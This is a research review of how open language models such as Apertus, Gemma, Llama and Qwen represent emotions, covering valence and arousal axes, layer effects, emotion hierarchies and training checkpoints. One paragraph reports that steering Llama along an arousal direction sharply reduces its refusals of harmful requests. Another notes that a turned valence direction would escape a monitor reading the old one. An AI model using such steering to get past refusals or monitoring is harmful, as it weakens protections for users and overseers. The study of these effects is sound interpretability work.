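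The same caution applies to numerical precision. Storing a model's weights in 8 bits instead of 16 saves memory but rounds them more coarsely. If the rounding changes one word early in a story, the rest of the story can change too. The third row may therefore reflect different stories more than any change in how the model represents emotion. Comparing the 8-bit and 16-bit versions on the same supplied passages would avoid this problem.

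Mistral's figures show how hard such numbers are to interpret. Its 8-bit stories agree with the given passages at .41 and its 16-bit stories at only .09, even though the 8-bit version differs from the passage method in one more respect. Someone who compared the two published studies would see only the .41. Reading it as the effect of precision would understate that effect in Mistral (.22), while reading the matching figure of .33 the same way would overstate it in Llama (.53).

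Even when two studies both extract emotion vectors from generated stories, a correlation between them is therefore hard to interpret unless their procedures match in detail. The earlier finding that generated stories separate emotions better than given passages held in all seven models where Jeong could compare them, but Jeong now accepts that it may also depend on the settings.

Comparing Mistral's generated-story table with Llama's would help to interpret the low agreement within models. If the tables agreed closely, each method would be measuring something stable, and models would share two different arrangements of emotion. If they didn't, the generated-story tables would probably be mostly noise. Jeong made both tables but doesn't report how they compare.

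### Shared ancestry and shared data

Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B have the highest agreement between families, at .92. Jeong takes this as a sign that a family's identity persists across a 2.7-fold difference in size, and says the two models share a lineage but were trained at different times on different mixtures of data.

According to Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024), the company made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, which means removing parts of the network. It then trained the smaller network partly to reproduce the predictions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, a technique called distillation. *Independence Tests for Language Models* confirms the pruning by using the models' weights to match each layer of the 3B model to the layer of Llama 3.1 8B it came from.

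The 3B model inherited weights from the 8B model and then learned from its outputs. Its tuned version is as close to the tuned 8B model (.919) as to its own base model (.918). This is good evidence that emotion geometry survives pruning and distillation, but it doesn't show that separately trained models arrive at the same arrangement.

Shared ancestry doesn't explain the rest of the agreement, because the nine pairs other than the Llama pair still average .82. But those nine pairs cover four separate lineages (Qwen, SmolLM2, Llama and Mistral), not five.

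Even models with no common ancestor may have trained on much of the same text. According to NVIDIA's documentation, Llama 3.2 was trained on up to 9 trillion tokens from publicly available sources, and other developers also draw heavily on the public web. Tests of model independence don't measure this overlap. *Independence Tests for Language Models* counts two models as independent if they started from separate random weights, even if they then trained on identical data.

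Jeong offers three explanations for the shared geometry and doesn't choose between them. Learning to predict text may produce it whatever the details of the model, it may come from overlapping training data, or it may reflect how English describes emotion. These explanations lead to different predictions for models trained on other corpora or in other languages. The study tests all twelve models on English passages and doesn't control their training data.

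## Valence and arousal in Apertus, Gemma 4 and other open models

Jeong's twelve models all read the same few passages, so it is hard to tell which similarities come from the models and which come from the passages. A June 2026 study varied the model and the text separately by having two small open models each write a set of emotion stories and then read both sets.

### Two readers and two writers

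The models are Apertus-8B, from the Swiss AI Initiative, and Google's Gemma 4 E4B, both instruction-tuned. The researchers used Anthropic's 171 emotions and nearly the same story prompt, but only nine stories per emotion, compared with 1,200 for Claude. That makes 1,539 stories from each model. Nine stories can cover at most nine of the 100 topics, so the effects of topic can't fully average out here either. Apertus's stories are longer than Gemma's (215 words on average, compared with 144) and vary more in length.

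At every layer they measured, the researchers correlated the emotions' positions on PC1 with valence ratings and their positions on PC2 with arousal ratings. These are the highest values:

| Reader | Writer | Best valence correlation | Best arousal correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Apertus | .72 (layer 23) | .21 (layer 1) |
| Apertus | Gemma 4 | .76 (layer 31) | .45 (layer 26) |
| Gemma 4 | Apertus | .79 (layer 13) | .20 (layer 40) |
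| Gemma 4 | Gemma 4 | .83 (layer 16) | .43 (layer 36) |

Valence is the main axis in all four combinations, at least at some layers. Picking the best of 31 or 40 layers inflates the figures a little, but layers near the valence peaks have similar correlations. When Apertus processes Gemma's stories, for example, every layer from 22 to 31 has a correlation between .72 and .76.

### Opposite depth profiles

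In Apertus, PC1 barely correlates with valence from layer 2 to layer 17 (.10 or less on both sets of stories). The correlation then rises steeply, passing .5 at layer 20 or 21 of 32, and stays high through the last layer measured.

Gemma 4 shows the opposite pattern to Apertus, with a sharp drop instead of a late rise. On Gemma's own stories, the correlation peaks at .83 at layer 16, about 38 percent of the way through the model, then drops to .14 at the next layer and never exceeds .21 again. On Apertus's stories, it falls from .75 to .13 at the same layer. Gemma's drop and Apertus's late rise both occur whichever model wrote the stories, so they seem to come from the models processing the stories. In Gemma's early layers, however, the correlation does depend on who wrote the stories. At layer 4, it is .67 on Gemma's own stories and only .01 on Apertus's.

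Copying the layer choice from the Claude study, two thirds of the way through the model, would miss Gemma 4's valence axis. At that depth, layer 28, the valence correlation is .10 on one set of stories and .02 on the other. A researcher who looked only there would have reported that Gemma 4 has no valence axis, although a dozen layers earlier it has the clearest one in the study.

The collapse also doesn't show that Gemma 4 stops representing valence. If some other difference between the vectors grows larger, valence drops to a lower component and its correlation with PC1 disappears.

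Something like this probably happens in Apertus's early layers. From layer 2 to layer 12, the valence correlation stays between .015 and .019 on one set of stories and between .089 and .093 on the other. Noise would vary more than that, which suggests that PC1 puts the emotions in nearly the same order at all eleven layers, and that this order has little to do with valence. Perhaps layer 2 adds a large vector to the residual stream that outweighs the valence differences until later layers increase them enough. Recomputing the components without that vector's direction would show whether the early layers already represent valence.

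### How the valence direction can turn while the geometry stays stable

The researchers also compared layers within each model. They used CKA to compare the whole arrangement of emotions at two layers. They also found the direction that best predicts valence at each layer and took the cosine between directions from different layers.

CKA and the cosine between valence directions can disagree completely. Suppose that joy and fear lie at opposite ends of the first coordinate at one layer, and that the next layer rotates every emotion vector by 90 degrees, which puts joy and fear at opposite ends of the second coordinate. The rotation preserves all the dot products between emotions, so the CKA between the layers is 1, but the cosine between the two valence directions is 0. A monitoring tool that read valence along the old direction would detect nothing at the new layer, even though the emotion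 geometry is identical. Raw coordinates are useless for comparing two models for the same reason.

However, rotation can't explain Gemma's collapse. When all the vectors rotate together, PC1 rotates with them, so each emotion keeps its position along PC1 and the correlation with the ratings stays the same.

A change in the order of the components could explain it, and this too can leave the geometry almost intact. Say that valence accounts for 20 percent of the variation at one layer and some unrelated axis for 18 percent, and that the two shares swap at the next layer. PC1 is now the unrelated axis, so its correlation with valence could fall to almost nothing. On these two axes alone, the CKA between the layers would be

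(20 × 18 + 18 × 20) / (20² + 18²) = .99

So a collapse in PC1's valence correlation is a much weaker sign of reorganisation than it looks. The same goes for comparisons between models.

Other measures of depth give different results. *Emotion2Skill* (2026) used emotion directions to label texts with 27 emotions and found the highest accuracy at layer 24 of 36 in Qwen3-8B and layer 26 of 40 in Qwen3-14B, which fits Anthropic's two-thirds rule. But the search started at layer 16 in the smaller model and layer 18 in the larger, so it would have missed an early peak like Gemma 4's.

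*Negative Before Positive* (2026) used activation patching, which copies activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another and records which layer changes the output most. In three models, the effect peaked 14 to 27 percent of the way through the layers for negative outcomes and 53 to 66 percent for good news. Patching locates the layers where valence most influences the output, which may not be the layers where valence dominates the differences between emotion vectors.

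### Arousal depends on the writer

Swapping the stories matters most for arousal. The best correlation is about .2 on Apertus's stories and .43 to .45 on Gemma's, whichever model reads them. Changing the reader shifts it by about .02 at most. For valence, both effects are small, and switching the reader changes the correlation more (about .07) than switching the writer (about .04).

The gap in arousal scores between Apertus and Gemma 4 comes from the stories they read. Apertus scores .21 on its own stories and Gemma 4 scores .43 on its own, but each model matches the other's score when it reads the other's stories. Without this swap, Gemma 4 would have seemed to represent arousal about twice as strongly as Apertus.

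The researchers suggest that the two sets differ in how many cues to arousal they contain. Apertus may write agitated and calm characters in similar ways. Story length, which ranges from 65 to 665 words in Apertus's set, is another possible explanation. If PC2 mainly reflects length, arousal would be on a lower component, which the reported correlations don't cover. Arousal was also fragile in Gemma 2 27B, where Hollowell found the correlation of .67 only with the full list of emotions and a late layer.

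In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a broader version of the swap on three models that read both images and text: Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Ministral-3-8B. They made vectors for six basic emotions from seven sources: stories by three different models, two collections of photographed faces and two sets of generated images. The median CKA between emotion vectors was .99 when two models used the same source and .90 when one model used two different sources. The gap was wider for similarity tables, with medians of .95 and .66. Valence was again more consistent across sources than arousal.

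That agrees with the result for Apertus and Gemma 4, but it is weaker evidence about story writers. Switching from stories to photographs is a much bigger change than switching writers. Much of the largest disagreement also comes from one of the face collections, where disgust ends up near happiness, and six emotions give only 15 pairs to compare.

A separate experiment in the same study is better evidence that models share an arrangement. Xing and colleagues fitted a map from Ministral-3's activations to Qwen3-VL's on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, without using the emotion vectors or their labels. Before mapping, the two models' vectors for the same emotion were almost at right angles. Afterwards, their cosines on one face collection were between .40 and .55. The mapped vectors could also steer the other model. Because the map was fitted without the emotion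 vectors, overfitting to them can't explain the match, but the cosines also show that much of each vector doesn't carry over.

### Gemma 2, Mistral and Llama on Reddit comments

Human-written texts avoid the problem of a model's writing style. Choi and Weber's *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* used GoEmotions, a set of about 58,000 Reddit comments that human raters labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. For each comment, the model had to pick the emotion from a list. Choi and Weber compared the emotions using only the activations from correct answers, about 19.4 percent of the total for Gemma-2-9B and 13.7 percent for Mistral-7B.

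They then trained a classifier to tell two emotions apart, and treated higher accuracy as a greater distance between them. From these distances they drew a two-dimensional map of the emotions at each layer, and rotated and rescaled it to fit human valence and arousal ratings as closely as possible. To test whether the fit was better than chance, they shuffled the emotion labels 2,000 times and refitted the map each time.

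In this test, 36 of 42 layers passed in Gemma-2-9B, 17 of 32 in Mistral-7B and 34 of 80 in Llama 3 70B. All of Mistral's last 14 layers passed, and the layers that passed in Llama were mostly late. Mistral and Llama therefore look somewhat like Apertus, where the match to human ratings also comes late. Gemma-2-9B does not look like Gemma 4. If Gemma 4's collapse after layer 16 were a trait of the Gemma family, few of Gemma-2-9B's later layers should have passed. The test is less strict than a PC1 correlation, though, because it can detect valence in any direction on the map.

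The layer counts shouldn't serve as a ranking of the models. When Choi and Weber replaced the classifier distances with plain cosine distances, they found significant fits broadly across all layers. The gap between Gemma-2-9B and Mistral may therefore have more to do with the classifiers' accuracy on Mistral's early layers, which is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing, than with how Mistral arranges emotions. The sample of models is also selective, because Choi and Weber tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 2 7B but dropped them for giving too few correct answers.

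### Axes fitted to a model's own ratings

The highest correlations for any open model come from Sun, Yan and colleagues' *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026). They also used GoEmotions, subtracting the average activation on neutral comments from the average for each of the 27 emotions. They had each model rate the emotion words for valence and arousal, then used regression to find the weighted mix of principal components that best reproduced those ratings.

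| Model | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | .97 | .87 |
| Qwen3-8B | .96 | .79 |
| Qwen3-14B | .97 | .81 |

This is an easier test than correlating PC1 with human ratings, because it compares a model with its own ratings, and a model could pass even if those ratings differed from people's. That matters little here, because when Sun and colleagues fitted the axes to human ratings instead, valence stayed at .97 and arousal rose in all three models, to .95 in Llama.

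The fitting matters more. PC1 is computed without the ratings, whereas the regression fits its weights to them, and the correlation is then computed on the same 27 emotions. Even if the ratings were unrelated to the components, an ordinary regression with ten components would explain on average 10/26 of the variation in 27 ratings, which is a correlation of about .6. Sun and colleagues used ridge regression, which penalises large weights and so reduces this effect without removing it. In Llama, PC1 alone reaches a correlation of .89 with valence at its best layer, and no single component exceeds .54 for arousal.

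Sun and colleagues projected 44,728 English words onto Llama's axes and compared the results with human ratings, which gives some idea of how much the axes depend on the data they were fitted to. The valence axis clearly carried over to the new words, with a correlation of .71, but the arousal axis barely did, with a correlation of .23. The drop from the Reddit comments can't all be attributed to overfitting, because isolated words are harder, particularly for arousal, which depends heavily on context.

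The three models have similar scores, but they also differ in how the axes affect their behaviour. Steering Llama towards higher arousal at a strength of 0.3 cut its refusals on a benchmark of harmful requests from 86.5 to 59.5 percent. Qwen3-14B still refused 87 percent at a strength of 0.45, and 67 percent at 3.0. Sun and colleagues estimate that the Qwen models need about seven times as much steering as Llama for a comparable effect. Part of the gap could come from the size of the activations, since the same addition has less effect in a model with larger activations.

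The effect doesn't have to work through anything like emotion. Sun and colleagues trace it partly to a reply's opening words. Llama's refusals mostly begin with "I can't", and moving along the arousal axis makes such openings more or less likely.

### Why these figures can't be ranked against Claude's

It is tempting to line up Llama's .97, Gemma 4's .83 and Claude's .81 as if they were scores on one test. They come from quite different procedures:

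| Model | Emotions compared | Ratings | What is correlated with valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45 | human | PC1, at a layer about two thirds of the way through |
| Apertus, Gemma 4 | probably all or nearly all of the 171 | a larger set than Claude's 45 | PC1, at the best layer |
| Llama 3.1, Qwen3 | 27 | the model's own | a fitted mix of components |

The entry for Apertus and Gemma 4 is partly an inference. The researchers mark correlations of about .15 as significant, which would require well over a hundred rated words. With 45 words, a correlation would have to reach about .29 to be significant.

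Each of these choices can change a correlation by more than the models differ. A list of mostly clearly pleasant and clearly unpleasant emotions will give a higher valence correlation than one with many mixed cases, such as nostalgic or stubborn. Even with identical procedures, the models' correlations would be hard to tell apart, because the .81 that Sofroniew and colleagues report for Claude is based on only 45 emotions, and all four peaks for Apertus and Gemma 4 are within its margin of error.

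## How emotion structure appears as models grow and train

Comparisons between finished models can't show how large a model must be, or how far into training, before its representations of emotion have a recognisable structure. At least the split between positive and negative can appear in small networks, where researchers found it years before anyone extracted 171 emotion vectors.

### Background: one unit, then one direction

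Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network read text one byte (roughly one character) at a time and updated a running summary of 4,096 numbers, called units. When they trained a simple classifier to separate favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, they found nearly all the useful information in one unit. A threshold on that unit alone classified 92.30 percent of a set of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 percent for a classifier using all 4,096 units.

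The network then generated favourable reviews when the team held the unit at 1 and unfavourable ones when they held it at −1. They give sample reviews but don't measure how reliably this works. Some of the unfavourable samples contain praise, perhaps because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star ones.

Radford and colleagues stress that the result depends heavily on the training text. Knowing whether a reviewer liked the product helps a network predict much of the rest of the review. They would not expect a network trained on novels to track a review's sentiment as precisely.

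Transformers also represent sentiment, but along a direction that involves many coordinates. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for this direction in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In the smallest GPT-2, they used five methods to find it from 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives, and the five directions had pairwise cosine similarities of .73 to .99.

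In the first of two tests of the direction's influence, they took a positive and a negative text and copied the activation from one to the other, but only along the sentiment direction. Using a direction optimised to change the output, this reversed Pythia 1.4B's classification of every artificial film review and 53.5 percent of real ones. A direction computed as a plain difference of means, the usual way to compute emotion vectors, reversed 81.8 percent of the artificial reviews and only 17.4 percent of the real ones. A random direction reversed almost none.

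The second test was to remove the sentiment direction. On real reviews that Pythia 2.8B had classified correctly, removing it at every token and layer cut accuracy from 100 to 62 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. Removing random directions changed the results by less than 1 percent. Removing the sentiment direction only at commas still lowered accuracy by 18 points. Commas have no sentiment, so the model must be gathering information there from the surrounding words.

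Tigges and colleagues are unsure whether they found one universal sentiment direction or only the main component of several more specific ones. The 171 emotion vectors suggest there are several, since valence is their first component but explains less than half of the variation. This raises the question of whether larger models add finer distinctions to the basic split between positive and negative emotion.

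### Building a tree from next-word probabilities

In *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for such distinctions. They started from a well-known emotion wheel from psychology, whose 135 words branch from broad emotions such as joy and anger into more specific ones.

OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 5,000 sentences expressing varied emotions. The team added "The emotion in this sentence is" to each one and recorded how much probability a model gave to each emotion word as the next word. For every pair of words a and b, they multiplied the two probabilities within each sentence and added up the products:

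C(a, b) = sum over sentences of p(a) × p(b)

Let T(a) be the sum of C(a, i) over all the emotion words i, including a itself. Word a becomes a child of word b if

C(a, b) / T(a) > t  and  C(a, b) / T(b) < C(a, b) / T(a)

where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. The first condition requires the model to favour "joy" in the sentences where it considers "optimism" likely. The second requires this to be less true the other way round.

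Here is an invented example with three sentences and three words:

| Sentence | joy | optimism | sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exam went better than she had hoped. | .8 | .2 | 0 |
| He felt sure that next year would be easier. | .5 | .4 | .1 |
| The dog never came home. | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For joy and optimism, C is .8 × .2 + .5 × .4, or .36. T is .6 for optimism and 1.3 for joy, so the ratio is .36/.6 = .60 for optimism and .36/1.3 = .28 for joy. With a threshold of .3, optimism goes under joy. Sadness stays on its own because it shares too little probability with either of the others.

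The two ratios in the second condition have the same numerator, so the condition only requires T(b) to be larger than T(a). If the emotion probabilities add up to about the same amount in every sentence, T is proportional to the total probability a word receives across all the sentences, so the parent is the more common answer. A word may be a common answer because its meaning is broad or just because it is common in English, and the algorithm can't distinguish the two.

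### Larger trees in larger models

Okawa and colleagues found no meaningful tree of emotion words in the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. They found one in Llama 3.1 8B, and larger, deeper trees in the 70B and 405B versions. Their main measure, total path length, is the sum of the depths of all the words in a tree, so it rises when the tree contains more emotion words as well as when they are nested more deeply. Total path length and average depth both increased with model size, and both trends held at several thresholds.

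The 70B model also produced a deeper tree than the 8B model both on human-written Reddit comments and when the added phrase used "sentiment" instead of "emotion". The trend among the Llama models therefore doesn't depend on GPT-4o's sentences or on one wording. The contrast with GPT-2 is harder to interpret because GPT-2 is much older and differs from Llama in training data as well as size.

A larger tree isn't necessarily a more human-like one. The team compared each Llama tree with the human emotion wheel in two ways, using either the clusters that words fall into or the number of steps between words in the tree:

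| Model | Correlation with the wheel, by cluster | Correlation with the wheel, by steps |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | .38 | .55 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .64 | .60 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | .51 | .55 |

The paper's claim that alignment with human psychology strengthens with scale holds from 8B to 70B, but both correlations fall at 405B.

### Richer representations or better labelling

The trees come from output probabilities, not activations, so a larger tree could mean that a model distinguishes more emotions internally or that it has become better at naming them.

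The smallest version of GPT-2 has a sentiment direction that affects its output, even though it has less than a tenth as many parameters as the version that produced no tree. The missing tree is therefore poor evidence that the larger version doesn't represent emotion. A model would also produce no tree if it spread its probability evenly over the 135 words, because the ratio C(a, b) / T(a) would then be 1/135 for every pair, which is under 1 percent and below any sensible threshold. One possible explanation is that the added phrase doesn't lead GPT-2 to predict an emotion word.

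Tree size can also change with the prompt. Okawa and colleagues had Llama 405B answer as 26 different kinds of people and built a tree for each. Most trees had around 100 links between parent and child, and the trees for a 10-year-old and a 70-year-old differed by 69 links. Personas whose trees had a longer total path also recognised emotions more accurately (r = .84). The prompt changes the model's activations but not its weights, so tree size can't be a fixed property of what the model has learned about emotion.

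In an appendix, the team also clustered the models' internal representations. The hierarchies again became deeper with model size, but their groupings didn't match those from psychology. The team takes this as a reason to prefer the output-based trees. It could equally mean that the match with psychology arises when the model chooses words. The choice of layer, or of what to subtract, could also explain the mismatch.

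A more direct comparison comes from Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, who measured both abilities on the same texts. They assembled about 400,000 short Reddit-style texts, some of them rewritten or generated by a model, and labelled each as neutral or as one of six emotions. They then asked each model for the label directly, and separately trained a probe to read it from the model's final layer. These are the percentages correct for the instruction-tuned models:

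| Model | Asked directly | Probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 51.0 | 71.7 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 62.0 | 75.1 | 13.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 76.4 | 78.7 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.7 | 80.6 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.1 | 74.0 | 15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75.8 | 76.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8 | 77.2 | 0.4 |

Probe accuracy rises with size, by about 9 points in Qwen3 and 3 in Llama, but the models' accuracy when asked directly rises far more, by 28 and 19 points. So the smallest models already contain much of the information, and larger models mainly get better at reporting it. Better labelling could therefore plausibly explain much of the growth in the emotion trees, although the trees distinguish 135 words and these probes distinguish only seven categories.

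Richer representations may not explain all of the modest rise in probe accuracy. Qwen3-32B supplied the labels, so a high score means matching the labels of a larger Qwen model, and Qwen3 8B may do that partly because the two models are related. Larger models also have wider activations, which give a probe more dimensions to use. In Llama, the choice of layer affects accuracy about as much as model size does. A probe halfway through Llama 3.2 3B scores 77.6 percent, slightly more than the final-layer probe on the 8B model.

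Zhang and Zhong also mapped the emotions using the probes' output probabilities. The emotions form tighter clusters in larger models, but a more accurate probe will produce tighter clusters almost automatically, so the maps mostly reflect how accurate the probes are and which emotions they confuse. In all four models plotted, joy is near surprise, anger overlaps with disgust, and fear is near sadness.

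Some of the information that probes pick up is vocabulary. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), the best probe chose the correct emotion out of ten for 63.6 percent of texts, but a classifier that used only word frequencies was correct for 54.6 percent, and guessing would give 10 percent. Zhang and Zhong compare their probes with one on the final token's embedding, which scores no better than chance because that embedding contains no information about the rest of the text. A word-frequency baseline would have shown how much of the smallest model's 71.7 percent requires a language model.

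### Size and agreement with human ratings

*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (Hong, Shao and Feng, 2026) tested whether larger models rate word meanings more like people do. Twenty Mandarin speakers and five models rated 766 Mandarin nouns and verbs on ten dimensions, including space, time, causality and emotion. The emotion scale ran from very negative to very positive, so in effect it measured valence.

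The models, from smallest to largest by outside estimates, were GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-v3, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Agreement with the human raters increased significantly along this order for eight of the ten dimensions, but not for emotion (p = .083) or animacy (how alive something is; p = .211).

A p-value of .083 is weak evidence for a trend, but it doesn't rule one out. The effect size is more informative. Based on the published statistics, a model's place in the order accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in agreement on emotion, compared with 9 to 39 percent on the eight other dimensions. These figures rest on only five models, although the analysis treats all 100 model-rater pairs as separate observations. The order is also uncertain, because OpenAI has not published the sizes of its models, and Hong and colleagues treat the order as a rough index of capability.

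The smaller models may have had little room to improve because their valence ratings were already close to people's. This would fit the .92 correlation between Claude Sonnet 4.5's valence ratings of English emotion words and human ratings. But the study lists emotion among the dimensions where models and people differ most, although that conclusion is based at least partly on recordings of brain activity during storytelling. Neither these ratings nor the Llama trees become steadily more human-like on emotion as model size increases.

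### Emotion directions during pretraining

Developers sometimes save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) used checkpoints from the open model CrystalCoder to track six emotions: anger, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and disgust.

At each checkpoint, an emotion's direction was computed from pairs of prompts that differed in whether they involved that emotion. The direction was the first principal component of the differences between the paired prompts' last-token activations. During the first 48 percent of pretraining, the direction for anger looked like noise at every layer. After 68 percent, activations in the higher layers matched it strongly, and the match later spread to more layers.

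Steering with the anger direction had no notable effect until about 68 percent of the way through training, when its effect increased sharply. Anger and fear became steerable earlier than sadness, surprise and disgust, which remained hard to steer at the end of training. Before steering worked, the model could write angrily when prompted to, so a failed steering attempt at an early checkpoint doesn't show that the model has learned nothing about the emotion.

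These percentages don't necessarily show when emotion representations first appear. The researchers briefly trained every checkpoint on dialogue before testing it, so the results don't describe the raw checkpoints. Their method also picks out whatever varies most among the differences. Early in training, that could be something other than the emotion, just as something other than valence seems to dominate the early layers of Apertus. A difference of means might have found a usable direction at an earlier checkpoint.

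The team also compared each emotion's direction across checkpoints using direct cosines, which make sense here because each checkpoint continues from the previous one's weights and coordinates. Around the time an emotion became steerable, the cosine dropped suddenly, so its direction had turned. As with the valence direction across layers, the turn doesn't show that the arrangement of emotions changed.

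### What public checkpoints could show

No published study seems to have tracked a full set of emotion vectors, such as the 171 used for Claude, through pretraining, although the necessary checkpoints are available for two public model series, OLMo-2 and Pythia. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) used them to study how activations in general spread out over their dimensions, and found that the spread went through three phases during pretraining. A study of emotion would therefore have to measure anisotropy at every checkpoint, or its early results could be as hard to interpret as those for Gemma-3 1B.

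Researchers could test this fairly simply by running one set of emotion stories, ideally by several writers, through a series of checkpoints and building a table of similarities between the emotion vectors at each one. Correlating each table with the final one would show when the arrangement settles. Early vectors will be noisy, so the researchers should also split the stories in half and check how well the two halves agree at each checkpoint. To look beyond valence, they would need to score pairs of unpleasant emotions separately.

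Comparing a model's table with one built from word counts in the same stories would help explain the result. If the model's table came to resemble the word-count table early in training and then stopped changing, the arrangement would probably come mostly from vocabulary. If it kept moving away from the word-count table as training continued, the model's growing ability to interpret context would be a more likely source.

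Pythia would be especially useful for separating the effect of size from that of training data, because its models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same texts in the same order. Comparing them at the same point in training would avoid the problem with GPT-2 and Llama, which differ in both size and training data. A small model late in training might also have the same arrangement of emotions as a large one much earlier. That would suggest that the arrangement depends on how well a model predicts text, and that size matters only because larger models learn to predict well sooner.

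Comparing Pythia with OLMo-2 at successive stages of training would show whether the two families' representations of emotion become more alike as they train. If they do, overlapping training data could be the reason. Researchers could examine this with Apertus, whose training data is public, as *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) points out. They could count how often emotion words occur together in that data and test whether the counts predict which of Apertus's emotion vectors lie close together.

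## Gemma 2 at three sizes, before and after instruction tuning

Google released a base and an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 at each of three sizes, 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. In a study published in October 2026, Hollowell compared the vectors for 171 emotions across all six models, using the method from the Claude study and the same 205,200 stories for each. The emotions are arranged almost identically in all six. Size and tuning make small differences, several of which contradicted his predictions.

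### The earlier replication on one model

A month earlier, Hollowell had published the replication on the 27B base model, which found correlations of .72 for valence and .67 for arousal. He had set no numerical thresholds for that study. He used qualitative criteria, such as whether the emotions form recognisable groups, and required each axis to hold up at different layers and with shorter lists of emotions. Only valence did, so he did not count arousal as replicated, even though its correlation was almost the same as Claude's .66.

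The ten clusters also matched Claude's fairly well. The adjusted Rand index, the usual score for comparing two groupings, is 1 when they are identical and about 0 when they agree only by chance. K-means starts from random points, so Hollowell ran it 50 times. Gemma's clusters averaged .66 against Claude's and .69 against those from other Gemma runs. The clusters for joy, anger and fear matched best.

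### Why the thresholds came first

With 205,200 stories, the sampling noise in an emotion vector is tiny, so even a trivial difference between two models can be statistically significant. And with six models, dozens of layers and many possible measures, anyone who tries enough combinations will find one that looks interesting. To guard against both problems, Hollowell preregistered his analysis in July 2026, before extracting vectors from the five new models. He fixed the measures, the direction in which he expected each to change, and for most of them the smallest change that would count.

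For a difference between two correlations, that threshold is .15. It comes from a standard transformation of a correlation r:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The standard error of z depends only on the number of items, here the 45 emotions with human ratings. For the difference between two separately measured correlations, it is √(2/42), or .22. Near r = .6, this corresponds to a difference of about .14 in r, which he rounded up. The threshold for a component's share of the variance is one percentage point, because the shares reported in the Claude paper differ by one point between a caption and a figure.

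Hollowell already had the 27B base results when he registered the study. He chose some details after extracting the vectors but before testing any differences, including to test the effect of size by comparing only the 2B and 27B models. He also ran analyses that he never registered, and he labels them as unregistered.

### Agreement among the six models

All six models read identical text with no chat formatting. Hollowell took the vectors from two thirds of the way through each model, which is layer 17 of 26 in the 2B models, 28 of 42 in the 9B models and 31 of 46 in the 27B models.

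| Model | PC1's share of variance | PC1 with valence | PC2 with arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B base | 31.6% | .71 | .50 |
| 2B tuned | 31.9% | .76 | .36 |
| 9B base | 29.8% | .72 | .58 |
| 9B tuned | 29.2% | .78 | .55 |
| 27B base | 26.7% | .72 | .67 |
| 27B tuned | 27.3% | .77 | .58 |

He compared the similarity table of each base model with that of its tuned version, and the tables of each pair of sizes at the same stage of training. Across these nine pairs of models, the cosines between tables range from .992 to .996.

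To find out how high the score could go, Hollowell compared each model with itself. For each emotion, he drew 1,200 stories at random from that emotion's 1,200, allowing repeats, and recomputed the vectors. Two sets of vectors made this way from the same model nearly always score .9976 or higher. So all nine pairs of models differ slightly more than the choice of stories can explain.

Comparing layers within a single model helps show how close .99 is. In the 27B base model, the tables from the first 22 layers agree with the table from layer 31 at only about .9, as Hollowell found in the earlier replication. The 2B and 27B models at two thirds of their depth are therefore more alike than the 27B model's own early and later layers.

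He had expected a base model and its tuned version to agree more closely than models of different sizes, but they didn't. The clusters match less exactly than the similarity tables do. Their scores range from .53 to .81, compared with .66 to .72 between repeated runs on one model. All nine pairs passed the registered threshold of .51, which came from an earlier test on the 27B base model. The threshold would be .54 if recalculated from the new data, and the pair of 2B and 27B base models, at .53, would just miss it.

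Given these results, Jeong's Gemma-3 1B looks more like an exception than a typical small Gemma model. Its base and tuned versions correlated at only .19, while even the 2B versions of Gemma 2 agree at above .99. The two studies use different statistics and texts, but those differences probably don't explain the whole gap. Number format remains a plausible cause, because Jeong used float16, which produced invalid values at layer 31 when Hollowell tried it on Gemma 2 27B. Hollowell used bfloat16 instead.

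### Predicting emotions the map has not seen

Two similarity tables can agree closely overall even when some individual emotions don't match. The held-out test described earlier is stricter because it checks each emotion separately. To go from the 2B base model to the 27B base model, for example, Hollowell put the 2B vectors for four fifths of the emotions in a matrix A, one per row, and the matching 27B vectors in a matrix B. He then found the rotation R and the single scale factor s that bring sAR as close as possible to B. He applied the same R and s to the remaining 2B vectors to predict the 27B vector for each of those emotions. For each prediction, he ranked all 171 real 27B vectors by how close they were to it. The prediction for guilty, for instance, gets rank 1 if the real vector for guilty is the closest. He repeated this with each fifth of the emotions held out in turn, which gave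 one prediction per emotion.

The 27B vectors have twice as many coordinates as the 2B vectors, so R maps the smaller space into the larger one without changing the angles between emotion vectors. R has no parameters specific to any one emotion. A random guess would rank the correct emotion first with probability 1/171.

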